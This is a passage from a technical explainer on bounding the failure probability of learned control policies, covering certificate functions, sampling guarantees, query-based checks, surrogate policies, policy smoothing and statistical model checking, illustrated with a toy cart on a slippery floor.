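The bound is loose because the score does not depend on how much time is left. A cart near the wall scores 0.5 whether it has 20 steps left or one, although its real chance of failing is 18.2% with 20 steps left and 1% with one. If $V$ takes the number of remaining steps as a second input, the values $f_k$ and $g_k$ from the backward calculation satisfy the conditions with $c = 0$, and the bound is exact. However, this makes $V$ more complicated, and therefore harder to find and check for a realistic system.

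If the cart slides in 2% of steps instead of 1%, the same $V$ still works with $c = 0.01$, and the bound over 20 steps becomes 20%. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system changes.

### When the horizon has no end

If $c = 0$, the bound is $V(\text{start})$ for every horizon, so it also covers a run that never ends. The score is then a supermartingale, which means its expected next value is never above its current value.

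This gives nothing useful for the cart, because a second slide is certain to happen eventually. Any valid certificate with $c = 0$ that depends only on position must therefore have $V(\text{start}) \ge 1$.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general version of this for systems with continuous dynamics and random disturbances from a known, bounded range. Such a system has a positive probability of staying in a closed, bounded safe region forever, from at least one starting state, only if the region contains a robust invariant set. This is a set of states that the system never leaves, whatever the disturbances are. The cart has no such set, because two slides in a row take it to the wall from anywhere between 0 and 3.

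Suppose a dock holds the cart in place between 1.05 and 1.1. The docked positions are a robust invariant set. A cart that starts at 3 takes five steps to reach the dock, and if it slides in any of them, it overshoots and eventually hits the wall. Let $V$ be 0 in the dock, 1 at distances of 1 or less, and $1 - 0.99^n$ for a cart that is $n$ steps from the dock. This certificate has $c = 0$ and proves that the cart fails with a probability of at most 4.90%, however long it runs. Wu, Ong and Xue split the problem in the same way. They compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, then bound the probability of reaching it safely.

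### Training a certificate and checking it

A person can guess $V$ for the cart, but for policies with several state variables, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, make $V$ a second neural network and search for it automatically. They require a run to reach a target without entering an unsafe region, with probability at least $p$. They scale the score differently, so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-p)$ in the unsafe region. It must also fall by a fixed amount per step, on average, until the run reaches the target. Because the score can't fall below 0, this condition also proves that the run doesn't wander forever.

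The search alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains $V$ on a list of states and penalizes it wherever it breaks a condition. The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If the check fails at any states, the verifier adds them to the learner's list, makes its grid finer and sends $V$ back for more training. The loop ends when a certificate passes or time runs out. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". Unlike the abstraction method of Vinzent and colleagues, the loop can't prove that a policy is unsafe.

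The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving its input by a distance $\tau$ changes its output by at most $L\tau$. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the constants of the certificate, the environment and the policy. If every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, the expected change in score between a grid point and its surroundings can differ by at most $\tau K$, where

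$$K = L_V\,(L_f\,(L_\pi + 1) + 1)$$

The verifier therefore demands an extra margin of $\tau K$ at each grid point.

The cart's certificate has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A simple replacement is $V(x) = 1 - x$ between 0 and 1, with $V = 0$ beyond 1 and $V = 1$ at the wall. It needs $c = 0.01$, which doubles the bound over 20 steps to 20%. Raising $c$ to 0.011 leaves a margin of 0.001 to cover the gaps between grid points. A common way to bound $L_\pi$ is to multiply the bounds for the network's layers, which gives 1 for the cart's policy. Since $L_V$ and $L_f$ are also 1, $K = 3$, and the verifier needs 4,500 grid points between 0 and 3 to prove a bound of 22%. The same spacing would take about 20 million points in two dimensions and about 91 billion in three.

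For this check, the verifier needs the policy's weights only to compute $L_\pi$, since it could find the action at each grid point by querying the policy. Bounding $L_\pi$ without the weights is a separate problem. The learner also needs the weights if it is allowed to change the policy.

The verifier needs the noise distribution to bound the expected score. It divides the possible noise values into cells, computes an upper bound on $V$ for each cell with interval arithmetic, and sums the bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. It also needs the environment's equations and the constant $L_f$.

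Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each search was limited to three hours. The highest probabilities of success they could prove were 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, so the bounds on the probability of failure over an unlimited horizon were between 6.7% and 9.6%.

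In those experiments the learner changed the policy as well as the certificate, which an evaluator who has received a finished policy can't do. A second experiment is closer to the evaluator's situation. The team trained policies only briefly, then tried to certify them without changing them, and failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also adjust the policy, it reached 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The briefly trained policies may have been unsafe, so the failures are weak evidence of how the method would handle a good policy that can't be changed. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) is somewhat encouraging because it presents a certificate for a noisy pendulum under a given neural controller. It trains the certificate from samples of the dynamics, but its verification still uses the system's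 equations.

### Proving very small failure probabilities

A bound of 7% is too high for most safety-critical uses, and a much lower one is hard to prove with the method as described. With $p$ = 99.9999%, the score has to rise from 1 in the starting region to 1,000,000 in the unsafe region. If the two regions are one unit apart, $L_V$ is at least 999,999, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine. Dividing $V$ by a million doesn't help, because it shrinks the margins by the same factor.

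Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to output the logarithm of the score. It then has to climb only from 0 to 13.8. The condition on the expected score becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(x')}\right] < V(x)$$

with a small margin as before. In one of their worked examples for $p$ = 99.99%, the change allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

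They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. One technique uses the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}|x|$, which shows that half of every ReLU is linear. In the linear half, they can multiply the weights of successive layers together before taking a bound, so opposite effects cancel. The effects of the cart's two hidden units cancel completely in this half, so the bound on $L_\pi$ falls from 1 to its true value, 0.5, and the grid shrinks from 4,500 points to 3,750.

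On four tasks with two state variables, Badings and colleagues proved 99.9999% in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Their own version of the older method could prove only 80% for the pendulum, and took 721 seconds. With three state variables, they reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on the other. With four, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs with different random seeds.

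That is a large improvement, but the systems are still very small. The results depend on knowing the environment's equations and the noise distribution, and the learner again adjusted the policy. The team started from policies trained with several common algorithms and usually succeeded, though no single group of settings worked for every task. They certified only the adjusted policies, so a customer would have to persuade the vendor to ship the adjusted version.

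### Checking a sample of transitions

An evaluator who lacks the weights or the noise distribution can check the certificate on randomly sampled transitions. The scenario approach provides a guarantee for this. It applies to optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints, one for each value of some random quantity. The evaluator draws $N$ constraints at random, solves the problem with only those, and wants to know how likely the solution is to violate the next random constraint. If the problem is convex and has $d$ unknowns, then

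$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

samples are enough to guarantee, with confidence $1 - \beta$, that this probability is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of unknowns matters because in a convex problem at most $d$ of the constraints hold the solution in place. The others act as a test of it.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 10$, the formula gives $N$ = 4,764. Increasing the confidence by lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-12}$ raises $N$ to only 7,527, while lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 instead raises it to 47,632.

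Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use this when both the dynamics and the noise are unknown. ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct.) Each sample pairs a state $x$, drawn at random from the safe region, with the next state $x'$ that the evaluator observes. The policy can be part of the unknown system, so its weights aren't needed. The certificate $h$ is a polynomial whose coefficients are solved for. It must be at least 0 in safe states and negative elsewhere, and every sampled transition must satisfy $h(x') \ge \gamma h(x)$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

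With nine coefficients and one slack variable, 4,764 transitions can support the claim that, from at least 90% of the safe states, the system stays safe in the next step with probability at least 90%. Raising both percentages to 99% takes 476,311 transitions. Both claims cover only a single step. Wu and colleagues argue that guarantees over longer horizons are generally infeasible for a system this opaque unless the evaluator has prior knowledge such as Lipschitz constants.

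### What the sample can miss

The scenario guarantee allows violations in a small fraction of the sampled distribution, but a run may spend most of its time in that fraction. The cart, for example, halves its distance to 1 at every step, so unless it slides, it is between 1 and 1.001 after at most 11 steps. Suppose a defect in the network made it drive the cart into the wall only from that strip. The strip makes up 0.033% of the positions between 0 and 3, so 4,764 uniformly drawn positions would have a 20% chance of missing it. The evaluator could then truthfully report that at most 1% of positions violate the condition, even though nearly every run crashes.

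Wu and colleagues propose applying their one-step guarantee again at each step while the system operates. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the safety of every run. It also doesn't give the probability of surviving 20 steps, because the fraction of safe states is a volume chosen before the system moves, and the cart's policy steers the cart into a tiny part of that volume.

One remedy is to sample only the noise and still require the condition to hold at every state. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) do this in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* and obtain guarantees over a finite horizon. Their method does not need the noise distribution, but it does need the system's equations, which for a learned policy include the network's weights.

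Another option is to draw the states from the policy's own runs, so that frequently visited states appear often in the sample. If at most 1% of transitions from these states violate the condition, a 20-step run contains at most 0.2 violations on average, so at most 20% of runs contain one. This bound is weak, but it applies to whole runs.

### Estimating the average, and using a network

The polynomial certificate has a different problem with the cart. A sample of 4,764 uniformly drawn transitions would contain about 16 in which a cart near the wall slides into it, and the procedure rejects the system if even one appears. Yet the cart easily satisfies the claim being tested, because it has at least a 99% chance of surviving the next step from every safe position.

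The certificate $V$ allows rare bad outcomes because its condition applies to an average, which can't be determined from one observed transition. From most positions, the score doesn't rise in 99 transitions out of 100 and rises by up to 0.5 in the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, 6.9 million transitions from one position are enough to estimate the expected score there to within 0.001 with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$. This bound holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and one that used the low variance would need far fewer transitions. The evaluator also needs a simulator that can restart repeatedly from the same state.

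Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers choose the certificate from data and then apply Chebyshev's inequality to its estimated averages. The inequality limits the error for one function fixed beforehand, so it doesn't automatically cover a function chosen using the same data. The search may favor functions whose averages happen to look good in that sample. Wu and colleagues say the guarantees in these papers need additional justification.

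Neural certificates also fall outside the scenario formula, because the conditions aren't convex in a network's weights. A replacement formula uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a family of functions can fit. For ten unknowns, it requires 49,072 samples, compared with 4,764 for the scenario formula. A certificate network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units has about 17,000 weights. If its VC dimension were also about 17,000, the replacement formula would require about 70 million samples.

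The evaluator can avoid this problem by training the network on one set of transitions, freezing it and testing it on a fresh set. If 1,375 fresh transitions contain no violation, then with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$ at most 1% of transitions violate the condition, however large the network is. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) similarly starts from a given candidate function and uses sampled runs only to find how strong a condition it satisfies. A fresh test set doesn't solve the other two problems, because the evaluator still has to estimate averages and rare violations may still be in the states that runs visit most often.

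### Sampling along the policy's own runs

Probably approximate safety verification builds barrier functions from runs of a learned policy, without a model of the environment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) extends this method by constructing two barrier functions, one of which tolerates fewer violations than the other, and generating new training situations from the states on which they disagree. Retraining on these situations narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the violation probability. The guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of the runs in deployment, which is a strong assumption for a policy that moves to a different floor.

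GS and colleagues object that constructing such a certificate is often infeasible when a vendor provides only a remote interface. Wu and colleagues show that hidden weights aren't a barrier in themselves, since observed transitions are enough for a one-step claim. The more serious difficulty is that an evaluator who can already collect independent complete runs doesn't need a certificate, because they can compute a bound from the number of runs that fail.

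## Replacing the weights with queries to the policy

An evaluator without the weights can still ask the policy what it would do in a given state. If runs can reach only finitely many states and the evaluator has a formal model of the environment, the evaluator can ask about every reachable state and compute the exact failure probability. In a continuous state space, queries always leave some states unchecked, and each way of covering those states requires a further assumption or a change to the policy.

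### Querying every reachable state

The evaluator begins at the start state, queries the policy for an action, and looks up the possible next states and their probabilities in the environment's model. They repeat this for every new state until they find no more. Because the policy determines the action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, a model that contains only states and transition probabilities. A model checker such as Storm then computes the failure probability from the chain, up to a small rounding error.

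For a cart that starts at 3 on the slippery floor, a horizon of 20 steps takes 39 queries. Before each step, a cart that has not slid has one possible position, so these positions take 20 queries. A slide in any of the first 19 steps takes the cart to a new position, where one more query shows that the policy keeps it still. The chain gives a failure probability of 1.69%. A different start needs its own 39 queries, so no finite number of queries covers every start between 2 and 3. The count is unusually low because the cart stops after a slide. If both outcomes of every step led to new positions, 20 steps would take about a million queries.

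In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the method to a policy that maintains three road bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9. Each year the policy chooses no work, minor repair, major repair or replacement for each bridge, within a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The trained policy reaches only 27,856 states through 227,468 transitions, and the tool built and checked this smaller chain in 51 seconds. The probability that a bridge fails was 3.55%, although a perfect policy could have brought it to 0. Gross made up most of the deterioration rates, so these figures describe the model and not real bridges.

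The policy network had four hidden layers of 512 neurons each, making it far larger than the networks in the abstraction experiments. Its size hardly matters because the tool only runs the network forwards. The method can also compute very small probabilities. Gross found that the policy exhausts its budget with a probability of 1.17 in a million, and an evaluator sampling runs would need several million of them to see this happen a few times.

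Queries also allow experiments on the policy's inputs. Gross changed the year given to the policy so that it always fell in the last four years of the plan, then rebuilt the chain. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%, which suggests that the policy performs too little maintenance near the end of the simulation. This is a concern for an owner who wants the bridges to last longer than 20 years.

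If the policy selects work that the budget doesn't allow, the tool substitutes the first permitted action in a fixed order. The result therefore applies to the policy together with this rule, and holds for the deployed system only if that system uses the same rule.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) used a hospital model small enough to analyse both with and without a policy, and found that the results for individual policies agreed with the limits computed for the full model.

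### When the policy draws its actions at random

A stochastic policy answers a query with a probability for each action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker follow every action whose probability is above zero and combine the policy's randomness with the environment's:

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s')$$

In their small example, the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to state C with 0.8, and going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

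They compared this with the shortcut of always taking the most probable action. Freeway is a simplified video game in which a chicken crosses a road. In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, and in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall under falling objects.

| Question | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: probability of crossing | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 s) |
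| Avoidance: probability of a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: probability of ever colliding | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

The last row shows why the longer computation is worth running. The shortcut gives the result that the climber never collides, but under the policy as trained the climber is certain to collide eventually, presumably because the question has no time limit.

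The method saves work for deterministic policies because their runs visit only part of the environment. The stochastic policies in these benchmarks lose that advantage, and in all three games the chain has exactly as many states as the environment has without any policy. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, however small, so every state that any sequence of actions can reach stays in the chain.

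Gross and Spieker give no maximum number of states, but they identify the growth in states and transitions as the main limit. Avoidance has 15,625 states, or 25³, which would fit three objects on a 5 × 5 grid. Another obstacle would raise the number to 390,625, and the computation would take over nine hours if the time per state stayed the same. The method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. A customer using a remote interface can't confirm that the policy has no memory, because the vendor's service could store earlier queries and answer differently later.

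The evaluator also needs the action probabilities. If the interface returns only a sampled action, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from repeated queries, and the result is no longer exact. For example, an action with a probability of 0.1% would probably not appear in 500 queries of the same state.

### Why finitely many queries leave gaps

Unlike interval analysis, a query covers only one point. To see how much can hide between the points, take the cart's policy $u$ and add three hidden units:

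$$v(x) = u(x) + 6000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-0.0005) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-0.001)\big]$$

The new policy $v$ equals $u$ everywhere except in a strip 0.001 wide that begins at $a$. In the middle of the strip, $v$ adds a move of 3 units, which drives the cart through the wall from any position up to 3.

Suppose an evaluator queries $u$ at finitely many positions and declares it safe. A strip, perhaps a narrower one, fits between the queried positions. The corresponding $v$ would have given the same answers, so the same procedure would have declared it safe too. This holds for any finite set of queries, so choosing them more cleverly doesn't help. A person who can read the weights would notice the 6,000 immediately.

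Random queries at least make the risk calculable. If a strip 0.001 wide lies somewhere in a range of 10, each uniformly drawn query hits it with probability 0.0001, and 10,000 queries all miss it with probability

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Reducing this to 1% takes about 46,000 queries. With two state variables and a square of the same width, it takes about 460 million. In one dimension, 10,000 evenly spaced queries are sure to hit a strip of this width, but the evaluator doesn't know the width in advance.

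A flaw in a policy may be an accident of training, but it can also be planted deliberately. Cryptographic results suggest that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal, so checking a policy only by querying it offers no protection against a vendor who wants to hide one.

### Sampling verifiers in the 2026 competition

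Some tools draw conclusions from queries anyway. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, one of which, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It spreads queries evenly over the input region, then searches for more extreme outputs near the inputs that gave the most extreme ones. If it finds a violation, it returns the input as a counterexample. If the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation, it reports that the property holds.

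The second verdict isn't a proof, because the true range of outputs may be wider than the search found. SobolBox's description calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and the version entered a year earlier carried the same warning in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In a mode for yes-or-no inputs, the tool never reports that a property holds.

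SobolBox came 12th. It entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track and solved 559 of their 1,794 problems (31%). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the network's weights and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems across all 24 benchmarks (94%). The comparison is rough because the sets of problems differ. The organizers counted two incorrect results for SobolBox and one for α,β-CROWN, which suggests that SobolBox's search rarely gives wrong answers on ordinary networks. But the organizers usually don't know the correct answer, so a false "holds" counts as an error only if another tool finds a counterexample.

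Of the 559 solved problems, 355 were counterexamples. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, so this part of the work can be done just as well without the weights. Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, as *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) acknowledges for a similar tool. Most of these competition problems concern a single call to the network, so even when a "holds" result is correct, the evaluator must still account for the environment and its randomness.

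### A known limit on how fast the action changes

The strip in $v$ is dangerous because the action changes by 3 units over a distance of 0.0005. A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the policy limits how fast the action can change. If $L$ is known, one query at $x$ determines the action at every state within distance $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$.

If $L = 0.5$ and the evaluator can tolerate an error of 0.05 in the action, each query covers 0.1 on either side, and 50 queries cover a range of 10. With ten state variables, the same spacing takes $50^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{17}$, which would take about 3,100 years at a million queries per second. Once the queries cover the states, each cell has a range of possible actions, and the evaluator can use the cells as groups in an abstraction.

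A requirement that depends on the action in only a few places needs far fewer queries. For the cart, two are enough. The evaluator asks for the actions at 1 and at 0, and both answers are 0. With $L = 0.5$ it follows that

$$x - u(x) \ge x - 0.5(x-1) > 1 \quad \text{for } x > 1, \qquad x - u(x) \ge x - 0.5x > 0 \quad \text{for } x > 0$$

The first inequality guarantees that the cart stays above 1 until it slides, and the second guarantees that it stays above 0 until it slides again. The cart's failure probability over 20 steps is therefore at most 1.69% for every start between 2 and 3. This bound is as good as the abstraction's, which used the weights.

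The bound is sensitive to the constant $L$. For the cart, multiplying the layers' bounds gives exactly $L = 1$. With this value, the same two answers show only that $x - u(x) \ge 1$, so the first slide might end exactly at the wall, and the bound rises to 18.2%.

The evaluator can't get $L$ from the queries either. The steepest slope between two queried points is only a lower bound on $L$, and the proof needs an upper bound. For $v$, queries that miss the strip give an estimate of 0.5, while the true constant is about 6,000. A proof based on an estimated constant is therefore unsound in cases like $v$, which are the ones that matter. The vendor, or an auditor whom both sides trust, has to compute $L$ from the weights.

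A policy that picks from a list of actions has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps from one action to another, but the action scores may have one. If the best score at some input exceeds the second-best by $m$ and each score has constant $L$, the chosen action can't change within a distance of $m/(2L)$ of that input. Calculating this distance again requires access to the scores.

### Verifying a stand-in for the policy

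An evaluator can also train a surrogate, a small network or decision tree that imitates the policy's answers, and verify the surrogate with methods that require access to its internals. A decision tree suits this purpose because it consists of conditions such as $x \le 1$. The evaluator must then show that the surrogate and the policy rarely disagree.

High agreement with the policy on a list of states doesn't guarantee that a surrogate meets the same safety requirements. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks and revise them to match a dataset of optimal actions. In one case the revision raised the agreement to 98.4% but made the policy violate a safety requirement on fuel reserves. The few states where two policies differ may be the ones that determine whether the requirement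 holds. If a surrogate disagreed with the policy in 1.6% of the states visited during a set of 20-step runs, as many as 32% of those runs could contain a disagreement.

A valid bound counts disagreements along runs. Imagine that the surrogate and the policy control two identical carts whose slides happen in the same steps. The carts stay together until the first state where the two choose different actions, so only runs that contain such a state can end differently:

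$$\Pr(\text{policy fails}) \le \Pr(\text{surrogate fails}) + \Pr(\text{a run of the surrogate contains a disagreement})$$

A verifier computes the first term on the right. To estimate the second, the evaluator simulates fresh runs of the surrogate and queries the policy for its action in every state they visit. If the policy and the surrogate choose the same action in every state of 459 runs, then with 99% confidence they disagree in at most 1% of runs.

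Suppose the evaluator has guessed the cart's formula from a few dozen queries and uses it as the surrogate. The surrogate's failure probability is 1.69%, so 459 runs without a disagreement bound the policy's failure probability at 2.69%. Proving the customer's limit of 2% requires reducing the disagreement term to 0.31%, which takes about 1,500 such runs. An evaluator who only counted the policy's failures would need more than 9,000 runs for a good chance of proving the same limit, because the slides make the count vary. Using the surrogate takes fewer runs because the verifier computes the effect of the slides exactly, leaving only the policy uncertain.

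That advantage depends on almost perfect imitation, which is easy for a network with two hidden units but hard for one with four layers of 512 units. A tree that imitates a large network this well may be too large to verify. With continuous actions, the surrogate's actions will usually differ slightly from the policy's, so the evaluator has to allow a tolerance and verify the surrogate for the worst action within it. Because the disagreement term is estimated from sampled runs, the bound holds on average over starting states, not for the worst one.

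### Adding noise to what the policy observes

The last approach changes the policy so that narrow deviations matter less. Kumar, Levine and Feizi, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), add fresh random noise to every observation before the policy receives it:

$$\tilde\pi(s) = \pi(s + \Delta), \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If someone shifts the observation by much less than $\sigma$, the distribution of noisy observations hardly changes, so the smoothed policy's behaviour hardly changes either. This holds for any network, so the evaluator doesn't need the weights or a Lipschitz constant. They run the smoothed policy many times and calculate how far its average reward could fall if an attacker or a faulty sensor shifted the observations by a limited amount. If the reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one, the average reward is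 the probability of staying safe.

The calculation in *CROP* (2021) subtracts two terms from the average reward $\hat F$ of $m$ runs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the certified average is

$$\hat F - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2H}{\pi}}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence, $H$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the largest shift in each step. The first term covers bad luck in sampling, and the second covers the shifts. Policy smoothing gives a tighter bound for the same situation. If $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the smoothed policy's probability of staying safe, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then the probability under attack is at least

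$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

The cart shows what smoothing can cost. It normally comes to rest just above 1, which is barely far enough from the wall to survive one slide. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, some observations make it look further away than it is, so it creeps forward past 1 and then fails at its first slide. The failure probability for a start at 3 rises from 1.69% to about 13%. If 13% of 10,000 smoothed runs fail, the two formulas certify the following upper bounds on the failure probability, with 99% confidence:

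| Largest shift per step | *CROP* | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 61% |

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) criticize both methods in *ReCePS*. They consider CROP's bound loose and point out that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the policy's reactions. Policy smoothing does cover them, but for general rewards it divides the total into thresholds and loses information about the distribution. ReCePS instead considers all distributions of runs within a certain distance of the observed one and finds the lowest average reward among them, which is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns. It solves this on a small sample and evaluates the solution on a larger, fresh one, for the same reason that a trained certificate function needs a fresh test set. Mu and colleagues report higher certified rewards than the earlier methods,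 and their approach also covers attacks that change some of the actions.

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed policy. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts an observation into any given strip 0.001 wide at most 0.4% of the time. The smoothed version of $v$ would therefore rarely act on its defect and could pass, while the original drives into the wall every time it starts in the middle of the strip. A customer who wants to rely on the result has to deploy the smoothed policy. They can do this without the vendor's help by adding the noise to the sensor readings before sending them to the interface. For the cart, the guarantee would not be worth the loss in performance, though a policy trained with the same noise should lose less performance.

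## Bounding the failure probability from complete runs

An evaluator who can't read the policy's weights or analyse the environment can still run the policy and record how each run ends. Statistical model checking uses these outcomes to bound the failure probability. The evaluator fixes the requirement, the horizon and the distribution of starting states, then draws independent runs, counts the failures and calculates an upper bound at a chosen confidence level. The horizon has to be finite, because otherwise a run that hasn't failed yet might still fail later.

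*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) points out that a policy matching an expert in all but one state can still fail often if its runs pass through that state. Checking single decisions therefore cannot replace checking complete runs.

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic use statistical model checking for neural controllers because methods that search the whole state space don't scale to realistic systems. The number of runs needed depends on the confidence and on how low the bound has to be, not on the size of the network or the number of states. A larger network or a longer horizon does make each run slower.

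### Counting failures

If $N$ runs are independent and each fails with the same probability, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure probability $\hat p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\hat p^{\,i}\,(1-\hat p)^{N-i} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the true failure probability exceeds the bound only if the runs produced so few failures that the chance of seeing that few or fewer was under 5%. The bound therefore has at least 95% confidence for every $N$ and every true failure probability. Statistical software computes it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$.

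If no run fails, the equation reduces to $\hat p = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$, and the number of runs needed to support a limit $p$ is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Limit on the failure probability | Runs without a failure, 95% confidence | Runs without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

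*SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, includes a check that either returns counterexamples or supports, with confidence $1-\delta$, the claim that the failure probability is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.

Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, but lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. At one second per run, the three million runs in the last row take 35 days, and if one of them fails, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million in total. For probabilities this small, evaluators usually need a simulation method that makes failures more frequent.

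The cart on the slippery floor has a true failure probability of 1.69%, so about 17 of 1,000 runs should fail. If 17 do, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 2.54%, and the evaluator can't certify the customer's limit of 2% even though the cart meets it. The true value is so close to the limit that the evaluator would need about 12,000 runs to have an 80% chance of certifying the cart.

A common shortcut treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed. After 17 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a plausible 95% upper bound of 2.37% on the failure probability. After no failures, it gives a bound of 0%, however few the runs. If the true failure probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 runs fails, so the bound is wrong at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns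 and colleagues (2024) found that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods and give incorrect results more often than their stated confidence levels allow. A customer should therefore ask which formula produced a bound.

### Rewards and yes-or-no decisions

Clopper–Pearson works only for outcomes of two kinds, such as "failed" and "safe". A customer may also want to know the average delivery time or energy use. Hoeffding's inequality covers any quantity that lies between known limits $a$ and $b$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true average $\mu$ and the average $\hat\mu$ of $N$ runs satisfy

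$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

An evaluator who wants to limit the error in both directions replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$. *RECREG* (2026) uses this two-sided formula. Estimating a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the results vary, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. For the cart's 17 failures in 1,000 runs, the one-sided version gives an upper bound of 5.6%, more than twice the Clopper–Pearson bound.

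Sometimes the customer only needs a yes or no. In that case a sequential test can save runs by checking the count after every run and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The evaluator first chooses a failure probability $p_0$ that is clearly acceptable and a higher one, $p_1$, that isn't. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, the test compares how well the two values explain the results:

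$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

If the evaluator accepts the policy when $\Lambda$ falls to 1/20 and rejects it when $\Lambda$ reaches 20, each kind of error has a probability of at most 5%.

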